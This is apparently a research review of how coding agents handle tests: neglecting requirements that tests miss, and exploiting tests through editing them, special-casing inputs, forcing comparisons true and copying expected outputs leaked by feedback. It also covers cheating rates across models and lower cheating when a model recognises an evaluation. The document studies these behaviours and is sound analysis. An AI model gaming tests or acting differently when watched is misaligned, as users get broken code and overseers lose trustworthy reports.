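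Missing library code is a fairer comparison, because an agent can leave it out with or without a demo. In the runs with tests, 8 of 48 parts were missing, all in three runs with the looser prompt. The results table lists no missing parts in the runs without tests, but according to an appendix, one of Claude's libraries had no code for moving around the table with the arrow keys. That part should probably count as missing under the audit's definition, which would make the comparison 8 of 48 against 1 of 24. Four of the eight missing parts were in one GPT-5.5 run.

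The need for a demo may also make this task unusual, because it gave the agents a second place to put working code, and copying the behaviour there was a direct way to pass the tests. Tests that import a function or run a command-line program usually run the code the user asked for. Ma and colleagues reply that professional developers also test component libraries through demos and know that the demo should use the library. That is a good reason to call the result a failure, but it doesn't show how often agents would fail this way on other tasks.

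### What tests omit when the agent can't see them

An agent can also neglect a requirement for reasons unrelated to visible tests. For comparison, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without showing it the tests used to judge its work (*Research Update*, August 2025). The agent's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time.

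METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. The table gives the number of patches with each problem, calculated from METR's percentages.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests written | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
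| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

One of the four added a function for cutting text without splitting an emoji in half. It did the same job as the human version, but it was longer, didn't use a helper function the project already had, and lacked tests and documentation. METR estimated that patches that passed the tests would take 26 minutes on average to fix, about a third of the time the original developers needed for a whole task.

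Four patches are too few to estimate a rate, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. In a follow-up by METR (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models without being told whether a person or a model had written them. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, where the tests are also hidden. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that their projects had already merged. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, they would have merged only about half of the model patches that passed the tests. Some rejected patches had functional faults, which better tests could have caught, but the only problem with others was poor code quality.

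*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) found almost no association between passing a benchmark's tests and following a project's design rules. The highest value was 0.12 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

In these studies, patches often missed requirements outside the tests even though no agent could see the tests. The studies therefore can't show whether visible tests would lead to more neglect. The Microsoft experiment ran agents both with and without visible tests, and some of its comparisons don't depend on a demo. When Claude wasn't given tests, each of the three libraries it built included the file needed to publish it as a package and 10 or 11 files of unit tests. None of Claude's six runs with visible tests produced either.

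This is better evidence that showing tests can change what an agent delivers, since it includes even the runs where the demo used the library. But an agent with 222 good tests has less need to write its own, and the missing package files partly reflect a different choice of build tools. GPT-5.5 wrote no unit tests even in the run where it ignored the supplied ones, so trying to pass the supplied tests can't be the only cause.

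### Checking the other requirements

Some of these requirements can also be turned into checks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects decide what would stop them from merging a patch. The benchmark uses ordinary tests, limits which files a patch may change, and has a model review the code's quality. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail.

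One task requires a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is the same, so a test of the output would pass. But if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of a long warning will go to the new place. The patch therefore fails the maintainer's criteria.

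In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), at 45.5%. The score combines functional errors with other problems, so it doesn't show how much current models lose on requirements that ordinary tests miss.

A fairly simple check for the data table would be to build a new application from the delivered library and run the browser tests on that application. This would have exposed the eight missing parts and shown whether the 12 unused ones worked.

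## Does repeated failure lead agents to exploit the tests?

In one SpecBench run, Codex replaced a partly working compiler with a table of stored answers. A single run can't show whether the failed tests led to the exploit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied the question with coding tasks that no agent can complete honestly. Agents exploited the tests on 33% of these tasks, and on 38% when they could submit several times with feedback after each failure.

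Repeated failure therefore seems to increase exploitation slightly, but most exploitation happened without the extra submissions. For some models, clearer instructions or a way to stop and ask for help made a much bigger difference.

### Tests that contradict the request

Zhong and colleagues took tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter a test in each task so that the test contradicted the written specification. An agent that passes must have followed the test instead of the specification. The agent's exploitation rate, which the paper calls the cheating rate, is the share of these tasks it passes.

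Each task has two altered versions. The one-off version changes a single expected value. In the median example, the expected result for [3, 1, 2] might change from 2 to 3. The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds a copy with a different answer, so [3, 1, 2] would have to give both 2 and 3. Each version covers 103 competition problems and 349 repository issues. For the repository issues, only altered tests that fail on both the reference fix and the unchanged code were kept.

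The agents could read and edit the test files, but were instructed not to modify the tests and to stop if they found a flawed one. Many passed anyway by editing the tests, special-casing the tested inputs or writing code that made a false comparison evaluate to true. GPT-5 exploited the tests on 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off competition problems.

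A pass is strong but imperfect evidence of exploitation. One altered test comes from an issue in the astronomy library Astropy, where a property tries to use an attribute that doesn't exist. The issue asks for the error message to name the missing attribute instead of the property. The altered test requires both names, but they can appear anywhere in the message, so a message that mentioned both would pass, arguably without breaking the specification.

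### What the extra submissions did

The rise from 33% to 38% is an average over the tested models on the conflicting repository tasks. On the ordinary versions of these tasks, with the tests visible, the extra submissions raised the pass rate from 80% to 83%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that agents become more inclined to exploit the tests after their legitimate attempts fail.

The comparison may understate the effect of failure. Agents working on repositories had a command line, so they could run the tests before submitting anything. The lower rate of 33% therefore includes agents that had failed repeatedly before they submitted.

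The five-point increase may also overstate how much failure inclines agents to exploit the tests. An attempted exploit that doesn't pass isn't counted as an exploit, and an agent with more submissions can use the feedback to fix it. Some of the increase may therefore come from agents that had already tried to exploit the tests and now succeeded. Separating these effects would require a condition with several submissions and no feedback.

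Zhong and colleagues found that agents exploited the tests more often when the original task was easy. If struggling with a task pushed agents towards exploits, one might expect more exploits on harder tasks. The finding is only weak evidence against this idea, however, because an agent may need to understand a good deal of code before even an exploit will pass.

According to Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*, Anthropic looked for signs of this process using classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. One was meant to detect "desperation". Its signal rose steadily while the model kept failing at a task and dropped sharply once the model found an exploit. This fits Zhong and colleagues' explanation. But a signal that tracked only whether the model was making progress would rise and fall in the same way, so the pattern doesn't show that desperation caused the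 exploit.

Agents also exploit tests for reasons other than failure. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

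The tasks and models differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, an example to copy seems to make agents much more likely to exploit the tests than another failure message does.

### Hiding the tests

Hiding the tests cut exploitation on the repository tasks to nearly zero, but it also lowered performance on the ordinary versions of those tasks. An agent that can't read a test has little chance of guessing which wrong answer would pass it. Hiding tests therefore removes the opportunity to exploit them, but the result doesn't show that the same agent would exploit them less if it could see them.

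When the agents could read the tests but not change them, ordinary performance recovered. Read-only access helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly exploited tests by editing them, but it left every other kind of exploit available. Zhong and colleagues recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only where possible, but an agent that needs failure details to repair its code keeps that benefit only with read-only tests.

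### Clearer instructions

Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on the conflicting competition problems. In the loosest, they told the agent to implement the function according to the specification, pass all the tests and leave the tests unmodified. In the strictest, they told it to look for flawed tests, to stop and explain if it found one, and not to shape its code to pass them.

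With better instructions, GPT-5's exploitation rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The choice of instructions made no statistically significant difference to performance on the ordinary problems.

No agent could fully obey the loosest instructions, because they asked it to pass all the tests, and doing so meant breaking the specification. An agent that followed the tests was still obeying part of its instructions. This conflict can explain at most part of the result, because both models also exploited the tests on more than 85% of the problems under the next loosest instructions, which didn't ask them to pass the tests.

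Stricter instructions had much less effect on the conflicting repository tasks than on the competition tasks. They lowered GPT-5's rate of exploiting the tests from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The competition results therefore greatly overstate how much a careful prompt helps on real code.

Some apparent cheating comes from instructions that a model can reasonably read in two ways. In a chess example from *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026), OpenAI's Astra was told in its prompt that it was being evaluated on "your ability" to play, and it used a chess engine in all 20 games. After Hoang added a file defining the phrase as the model's own reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games.

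### A way to stop

Under the strict instructions in *ImpossibleBench*, agents were supposed to stop when they found a flawed test, but if their submission still failed the test, they just received another failure report. Zhong and colleagues therefore let agents end the episode immediately by submitting the text `flag_for_human_intervention` if they found an error in the task.

On the conflicting repository tasks, this lowered GPT-5's exploitation rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Ordinary performance fell relatively little, so the agents weren't giving up on everything.

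GPT-5 was supposed to flag a task only after finding an error in it. In the original experiment, it could therefore probably also recognise the conflict in many of the tasks it flagged, and exploited the tests when it had no other way to end the failures. Repeated failure may matter mainly when an agent can't report that the task itself is wrong.

Codex already lets the model stop at any point and give a written answer. A scaffold that keeps sending the agent back to work until every test passes is more likely to lack this option.

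### Impossible tasks and ordinary ones

In ordinary work, a failed test usually means that the code is wrong, and the agent should try again because an honest solution normally exists. In *ImpossibleBench*, an honest agent fails however long it works, so GPT-5's 54% doesn't estimate how often it exploits tests in everyday programming. When Han and colleagues gave TDFlow correct tests that it couldn't edit, their reviewers found only seven exploits in 800 runs.

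Agents do exploit tests on solvable tasks, though. Zhong and colleagues had models monitor runs on the ordinary versions of their tasks, then checked some of the flagged runs. Most of those they checked were real cases, including edited tests and special-casing. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user complaints about AI agents, 45 of which involve tampering with tests. Nobody has verified these complaints, and the number of tasks the agents worked on is unknown, so the complaints don't show how often tampering happens.

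The one-off tasks are realistic in one respect, because agents often encounter wrong tests. OpenAI's audit found wrong tests in a professional benchmark, and models write many wrong tests themselves. The conflicting tasks are more artificial. A test suite that requires two different outputs for the same input must be rare in a maintained project, since no version of the code could have passed it.

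Even with a one-off change, following the test can be an honest mistake. One issue calls for replacing the outdated option names `db` and `passwd` in Django's MySQL code with `database` and `password`. The altered test requires the code to use the value of `db` when a user supplies both `db` and `database`. Claude Opus 4.1 decided that the test was meant to preserve compatibility with older code, and gave the old name priority.

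That contradicts the issue report, but existing tests often record requirements that a report leaves out, and a human developer might have drawn the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4, acting as a monitor, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agent invented a justification or misunderstood the task.

Researchers can also measure exploitation without making the task impossible. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable exploits in command-line and coding tasks, so software can record when an agent uses one. Researchers then don't have to guess an agent's motives from a failed hidden test.

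### Rates for newer models

*ImpossibleBench* tested models from 2025. Anthropic now tests its models on its own impossible coding problems and publishes the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Two sets of notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Reward Hacking* and *Claude Code*, give an exploitation rate of 37.5%, or 20.0% when the prompt told the model not to exploit the tests. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively. The agents had tools similar to those in Claude Code.

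Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of any Claude model up to then, but it still exploited the tests on one problem in five after being explicitly told not to. On impossible tasks that involved using a graphical interface, the same kind of instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised Opus 4.6's from 24.0% to 31.6%.

The widest comparison of models from late 2026 is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. It measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker's page with rates from the same test reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

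| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the top few models is uncertain. But the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance. Training may explain part of that gap, since a model can learn to exploit tests if the exploits earn a reward.

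These rates can't be compared with GPT-5's 54% to show progress, because Gray Swan's tasks are different and its definition of cheating covers more than exploiting tests. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The tracker's overall rates also don't show whether agents cheated more after repeated failures.

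Cheating rates for the same model vary a lot between tests. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the benchmark MirrorCode, according to a METR finding quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), compared with 45.0% on Anthropic's impossible problems. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's results, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports rates of about 10% for Fable and 30% for Opus on an unfinished benchmark built to tempt agents into cheating.

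Low rates may also depend on whether the task appears to be a test. In one of those environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, but if the effect is general, newer models could exploit tests more often in ordinary work than their benchmark results suggest.

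## What does each level of failure detail reveal?

The *ImpossibleBench* experiments either hid the tests or let agents read them, but there are many options in between. An environment can report only that something failed, or it can also give the test's name, the input or the expected output.

An agent needs a test's input and expected output to special-case it. Less detailed feedback can still help the agent repair the code. For example, a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when an error occurred, sometimes points to the faulty line. But error messages often reveal more than the environment's designer intended, and an agent can sometimes infer what is missing.

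### From no message to the test's code

The table shows eight levels of failure detail for the first program in the median example, which returns 1 for [3, 1, 2] because it doesn't sort the list. Suppose the test on that list is named `test_unsorted_list`. Each level adds its message to those in the rows above.

| Failure detail | Message | What it helps the agent find | Shortcut it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
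| Nothing until the final reward | None | Nothing during the episode | None |
| Pass or fail flag | Tests failed | Whether the program needs more work | Guessing until the flag changes |
| Number of tests passed | 1 of 2 tests passed | Whether an edit helped | Checking guesses one at a time |
| Names of failed tests | Failed: `test_unsorted_list` | The broken behaviour, if the name describes it | Guessing the input from the name |
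| Error type and stack trace | AssertionError in `test_unsorted_list` | The line where a program crashed | Catching the error and returning any value |
| Failing input | Input: [3, 1, 2] | A case to work through | Special-casing, if the agent can work out the answer |
| Expected and actual output | Expected 2, got 1 | How the result is wrong | Copying the expected output |
| Test source code | `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` and `assert median([5]) == 5` | Everything the tests check | Special-casing every visible test |

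With only a pass/fail flag, the agent has to find the bug by rereading its program, which may be enough for a one-line function. A count of failed tests also lets it compare two versions of the program.

How much a test's name helps depends on who chose it. `test_unsorted_list` almost identifies the bug, while `test_2` adds nothing. Names can also reveal answers, because the Python test tool pytest builds some of them from a test's values. For example, a median test could appear as `test_median[xs0-2]`, where 2 is the expected output.

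A stack trace is most useful after a crash. On an empty list, the first median program stops with an IndexError, and the trace gives the line where it tried to read a missing element. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures in LLM-Generated Code* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) explains why wrong answers are harder to trace. A crash usually happens close to the fault, as soon as some value goes wrong, but an assertion fails only after the wrong value has reached the output. The trace then points to the same line of the test wherever the fault is.

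Failed assertions also tend to remain after repair loops. With four Qwen2.5 models, they accounted for 79% of the failures left after five repair attempts on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, and all of those left on HumanEval.

If the agent has the failing input and can run code, it can reproduce the failure and print intermediate values. To special-case the test, it also needs the expected output, which it can often work out. The median of 3, 1 and 2 is obvious. On a harder problem, the agent could compute the answer with a program that is correct but too slow to submit, then store it. It could also guess. In the median example, the first program failed by returning 1, so the answer must be 2 or 3.

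An agent may be able to recover a test input that the environment withholds. The agent's program receives the input when the test runs, so a program that raises an error containing its argument would put the input, such as [3, 1, 2], in the stack trace.

With the test source code, an agent can also see the tests that passed and the exact form of each check. For example, it can see that neither median test uses an even-length list. It might then check that case itself, or ignore the case because it can pass without handling it.

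### How much one run can reveal

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A message that can take M different forms carries at most log₂ M bits. For one run of 20 tests, the limits are:

- **One flag for the whole suite:** 2 possible messages, so 1 bit.
- **The number of tests passed:** 21 possible messages, from 0 to 20, so log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits.
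- **A separate flag for each test:** 2²⁰ possible messages, so 20 bits.

A run reaches these limits only if every possible message is equally likely. If 10% of a model's programs pass the whole suite, the single flag carries about 0.47 bits on average. If each test had an independent 50% chance of passing, the count would carry about 3.2 bits, because counts near 10 would be much more common than 0 or 20. Separate flags usually carry far less than 20 bits, because tests tend to fail together. For example, if 15 of the 20 tests used lists that needed sorting, the first median program might fail all 15 for the same reason.

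More detailed feedback also lets an agent extract the expected answers in fewer runs. Suppose an agent knows the inputs of 20 tests whose expected outputs are all either yes or no. If it sees a separate pass or fail flag for each test, it can learn every answer in one run by submitting a program that always returns yes. The answer is yes for the tests that pass and no for the others. If it sees only the number of tests passed, it can change one answer at a time and see whether the count rises or falls, which takes at most 20 runs. If it sees only one flag for the whole suite, it might have to try about a million combinations.

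Blind trial and error is also slow for honest repair. Adnan and Kuhn imagine 1,000 equally likely edits, only one of which is correct. Identifying it takes about 10 bits of information, but the pass/fail flag from one attempt gives only about 0.011 bits on average because almost every edit fails. A model can do better if it already has a good idea of which edits are likely to work.

When the environment gives no feedback during the episode, training can use only the final reward. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) calls such a reward an information bottleneck. GRPO gives every token in a program the same advantage, so it doesn't single out the faulty part. If every program in a group fails with the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

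An expected output can contain far more information than a pass/fail flag. A 16-digit number can carry about 53 bits, and the agent can copy the number straight into the program without inferring anything.

### Information about the bug and about the answer

The number of bits in a message doesn't show how useful it is, because the message may be about the bug, the answer or neither. Adnan and Kuhn measure only information about where the bug is. If L is the faulty line and o is the feedback, this is

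I(L; o) = H(L) − H(L | o),

where H(L) is the uncertainty about the line before the feedback and H(L | o) is the average uncertainty afterwards. With 32 equally likely lines, H(L) is 5 bits. For a fixed program and a fixed failing test, they show that

I(L; flag) ≤ I(L; returned value) ≤ I(L; execution trace).

An execution trace records the values of a program's variables at every step, so it contains much more than a stack trace. The returned value is the last entry in the execution trace, and the pass/fail flag depends only on whether that value matches the expected one. Each reduction, from trace to value and from value to flag, can therefore lose information about the bug but can't add any.

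The same formula can measure information about the expected output if that output replaces L. A stack trace can score high for the bug and close to zero for the expected output. *ExecCritic* gives an example from Django, which has to build exclusive-or (XOR) conditions out of other operations on databases that don't support them. The repair agent's first patch used XOR again inside the replacement, so Django kept re-entering the same code. The feedback was a recursion error, with the previous line marked as repeated 959 more times. The agent traced the error to the XOR in its patch and changed it to AND. The quoted error didn't include the query's correct result, so it gave the agent no answer to hard-code.

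In the median example, an agent that knows the answer must be 1, 2 or 3 gains at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits from the message "expected 2". That is less than the most it could gain from a count over 20 tests, but if the agent also has the input, it is enough to write the special-casing program.

One message can also help an agent either repair a bug or hard-code the expected output. In another *ExecCritic* example, the documentation tool Sphinx split the type `dict(str, str)` at its comma. The feedback showed the expected text, `name (dict(str, str)) - blah blah`, next to the garbled version. The agent had been editing the wrong parser, and after this feedback it found the right one. A patch could have hard-coded the expected text from the message, but the agent's repair also worked on the official test, which used a different type.

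The number of bits a message gives about the faulty line is an incomplete measure of how much it helps. The median function has only one line in its body, so identifying that line gives zero bits, but the agent still has to realise that a sort is missing. A model may also be unable to use information in the message. Adnan and Kuhn note that a long execution trace can distract a model from the relevant part. But without a trace, the model has to work out each step itself. At 98% accuracy per step, it would complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

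### Feedback in real environments

Published feedback templates range from giving only the category of failure to showing the test's code. One of the sparsest is in *PROBE* (2026), a code generation benchmark that reports only whether the failure was a wrong output, a compilation error, a runtime error or a timeout. Counting success as a fifth outcome, each result conveys at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits and includes no test input or output to copy.

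| Source | After a wrong answer | After a crash | Is the test's code visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PROBE* | Type of failure | Type of failure | No |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Input, expected and actual output | Error type, line number and last input | No |
| Gehring and colleagues, CodeContests | Input, expected and actual output | Input and stack trace | No |
| Gehring and colleagues, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ | The assertion and the values it compared | The assertion and stack trace | Yes |
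| *ExecCritic* | Names of failed tests and end of raw output | Names of failed tests and end of raw output | No, but traces can reveal lines of it |

The two RLEF templates differ partly because their tests take different forms. A CodeContests test is an input and an output, while a HumanEval+ test is a line of Python, so quoting a failed HumanEval+ test shows its code. The HumanEval+ and MBPP+ messages also list the tests that passed.

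Hübotter and colleagues modelled their feedback messages on LeetCode, a website for practising programming. One published example shows that a program returned 14 instead of the expected 25.83333, which an agent would be unlikely to guess. The messages cut off some long inputs, which makes it harder for a program to match an input exactly, although it could still recognise one by its first few values.

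In this work, the model that wrote the failed program rescores each of the program's tokens with the feedback message in its prompt, rather than writing a new program. Training then moves the model's predictions without the message towards its predictions with the message. An expected output in the message could therefore affect the weights directly, as well as through the reward.

*ExecCritic* trains its repair agent with feedback from one real fail-to-pass test, hiding the test's code and limiting the feedback to 6,000 characters. Its published template for generated tests also includes the test's filename and the command that runs it. How much the raw output reveals depends on the test, as the Django and Sphinx examples show. If a trace included the median test's assertion, `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2`, the agent would see the input and expected output even with the rest of the file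 hidden.

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) uses a similar level of detail, returning an assertion message or a stack trace when a test fails. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a bare verdict and raw diagnostics with a critique written by a language model. How much a critique reveals can vary, because a critic that knows the expected output could describe the bug without giving the answer, or could repeat the answer.

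Large open collections of training tasks often withhold the tests that set the reward. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) describes about 198,000 software engineering tasks whose test patches, expected outputs and grading scripts are hidden from the agent until scoring. The agent therefore gets no feedback from these tests until the final reward.

Some of the original datasets would have let an agent read the tests themselves, even if the environment never sent it a message about them. R2E-Gym left its grading tests in a readable folder inside the container, and Multi-SWE did the same with its grading scripts and test patch. Prime Intellect warns that hiding the files is only a partial defence while grading runs in the same container as the agent, and plans to move grading to a separate one.

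You can't tell how much an agent sees from a description of how its environment grades programs. NVIDIA's *Browse Environments*, a catalogue of more than 100 environments, lists one that checks software patches by running pytest, but pytest's output can be reduced to a single pass/fail flag or passed on with lines of the test's code. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) recommends that papers report how detailed the feedback is, which tests the agent can identify, how many rounds of feedback it gets, and whether the feedback comes from public or hidden tests.

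## What happens when failure detail is added or withheld?

A model can receive failure detail at inference, while it works on a task, or during training. Feedback used only in training can still shape the weights, but the finished model has to write programs without it.

At inference, adding or removing failure detail has usually changed results by only a few percentage points, sometimes for the worse. The reported gains from detailed feedback are much larger in some training experiments, but that feedback also included correct solutions or advice from a stronger model, so the gains can't all be attributed to failure detail.

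### Hiding the test

Ahmed and colleagues varied the failure detail in their refinement loop, where a model has up to 15 rounds to make a failing patch pass a generated test. The full prompt contained the test and extra diagnosis, such as the line that seemed to cause the bug, the relevant line of the issue report, and a function the model had asked to see. The researchers then hid the test, and finally removed the diagnosis too, which left the model with little more than a pass/fail flag.

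| Model | Shown to the model | Newly passing patches | Correct | Wrong | Overfitting rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Test and diagnosis | 22 | 8 | 14 | 63.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Diagnosis only | 18 | 5 | 13 | 72.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Neither | 14 | 6 | 8 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o | Test and diagnosis | 22 | 9 | 13 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | Diagnosis only | 17 | 5 | 12 | 70.6 |
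| GPT-4o | Neither | 16 | 5 | 11 | 68.8 |

Claude's overfitting rate is lowest when everything is hidden, while GPT-4o's is lowest when everything is shown. Both models produce the most correct patches when everything is shown, by a margin of two to four.

These counts are too small to rank the options. The loop started with 220 failing patches from Claude and 273 from GPT-4o, so a difference of three correct patches is about 1% of either total. The 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 79% for Claude's 57.1% and about 49% to 88% for its 72.2%.

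A larger sample wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the overfitting rate covers only the patches that newly passed, and different patches passed in each condition. Removing information could lower the rate just by keeping the model from passing the tests on harder issues.

The counts of correct patches also need adjusting. When Claude saw everything, its eight correct patches were a net gain of only five issues. Ahmed and colleagues report this adjustment only for that condition, and one of the same size in the other conditions could change the order of 5, 6 and 8. Some patches, including 3 of Claude's 22, passed only because the loop rewrote the test and left the patch unchanged.

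In every condition in the table, more than half of the newly passing patches were wrong, which shows that a model can overfit a test it can't see. With 15 rounds, it can get a wrong patch past an incomplete test by trial and error. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, hiding the tests nearly eliminated exploitation, because a program could pass only by giving a particular wrong answer.

### More failures, or more about one failure

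Gehring and colleagues instead gave more feedback to models they had already trained with RLEF. They ran each program on 20 tests, including private ones, whereas most problems normally have only one or two public tests. The feedback message described up to eight failures.

The 70B model's score rose from 38.0% to 41.2% on the test problems and from 37.5% to 40.4% on the validation problems. The 8B model's score fell from 16.0% to 14.4% on the test problems but rose from 17.2% to 18.1% on the validation problems. The 70B model's gain on the test problems is uncertain, because its score with ordinary feedback is 40.1% in the paper's main results, which would leave a gain of only 1.1 points.

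This experiment changed more than the length of the message. Running 20 tests also makes it less likely that a wrong program passes them all and ends the episode early, so the model presumably got more chances to repair its work. That would help even if the model ignored the messages. The private tests also counted towards the final score, so the messages revealed some of the answers the final program had to produce. The small gains suggest that neither model made much use of those answers.

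The 8B model may have struggled with long messages, since the feedback in its training came only from public tests. But its score dropped by fewer than three problems out of 165 on the test set, and rose by about one out of 117 on the validation set.

Adnan and Kuhn compared giving more detail about one failure with showing more failures. Four Qwen2.5 models first tried to repair their programs using ordinary failure messages, which gave the input, the expected output and the actual output. On tasks where this had failed five times and left a wrong answer, the models started again with a limit of six programs. They either wrote six independent programs or wrote one and repaired it using execution traces. The traces appeared as comments in the program's code, showing each variable's values next to the line that set them.

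The table gives the number of tasks solved, added up over the four models.

| Benchmark | Tasks left unsolved | Independent programs | Trace of one failed test | Traces of all failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

(The paper's abstract gives a repair rate of 26.7% for traces on BigCodeBench, but 299 of 1,014 is 29.5%.)

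Providing one trace worked better than providing all of them on each benchmark. Both versions had the same budget and differed only in the number of traces, so this is fairly good evidence that extra detail can hurt performance. But the 32B model solved slightly more BigCodeBench tasks with all the traces than with one (66 vs. 63).

The comparison with independent programs is harder to interpret. On BigCodeBench, 72 more tasks were solved with one trace than with independent programs, but the prompts with traces also contained the ordinary failure message. No group restarted with only that message, so some of the lead may come from the message rather than the trace. The earlier failures don't rule this out, because a new first program may be easier to repair than the old one.

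On LiveCodeBench, traces didn't help even with the public tests, for which the model could see every detail. Programs passed all the public tests on 27.8% of problems with ordinary repair, 28.5% with one trace and 26.5% with all traces. Adnan and Kuhn's explanation is that a trace helps with a slip, such as a wrong loop condition, but not with a wrong algorithm. If a program correctly implements a wrong algorithm, every value in the trace follows from the line before it, so nothing in the trace looks wrong.

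### Presenting the same failures differently

The format of the feedback seems to matter even less than the amount. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 31 Python tasks where a program has to work and resist attack, such as deleting files without letting an attacker reach files elsewhere on the computer. The models were four versions of Qwen with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

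In the main comparison, a model wrote one program from the requirements, and each feedback method started from that program, so chance differences between first drafts did not affect the comparison. The model could revise its program up to twice. Raw feedback contained the logs of all failed visible tests. Structured feedback covered at most two failures, with security failures first, and gave a short description of the violated property and the end of the log for each. Hidden tests then checked the final program with other inputs and other kinds of attack.

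The experiment produced 465 first programs. Of these, 213 passed every visible test, so the model received no feedback and made no changes. Raw feedback on the other 252 fixed 83 programs and broke 3, while structured feedback fixed 80 and broke none. In a program-by-program comparison, each method won six times and they tied 453 times. The 213 unrevised programs were automatic ties, but the methods also tied on 240 of the 252 revised programs.

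On two of its three benchmarks, the study also included a method that showed the log of one randomly chosen failed test. On CodeGuard+, one of those two benchmarks, this method had the same success rates as raw and structured feedback (78.2% for one model and 94.5% for the other).

Liang and colleagues conclude that receiving any executable failure reliably helps, and that how the failure is presented matters only occasionally. The results support the claim about presentation, at least for these small tasks. The evidence that receiving a failure helps is weaker, because the comparison was with an unrevised program. The 83 repairs therefore include any that the model would have made if simply asked to try again. The study also has no condition in which the model is told only that its program failed, so it can't show how much the logs contributed.

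The presentation of feedback did matter in a few cases. On one file-handling task, raw feedback led to a correct program after one revision. With structured feedback, the model used both revisions and ended with a program that was secure but could no longer delete nested files. None of the study's comparisons between methods is statistically significant.

A bigger obstacle was that the visible tests missed some faults. With raw feedback, 147 more programs passed all the visible tests, but 37 of these (25%) failed a hidden test. More detailed messages couldn't have helped with these faults, because once the visible tests passed, there was no failure to describe.

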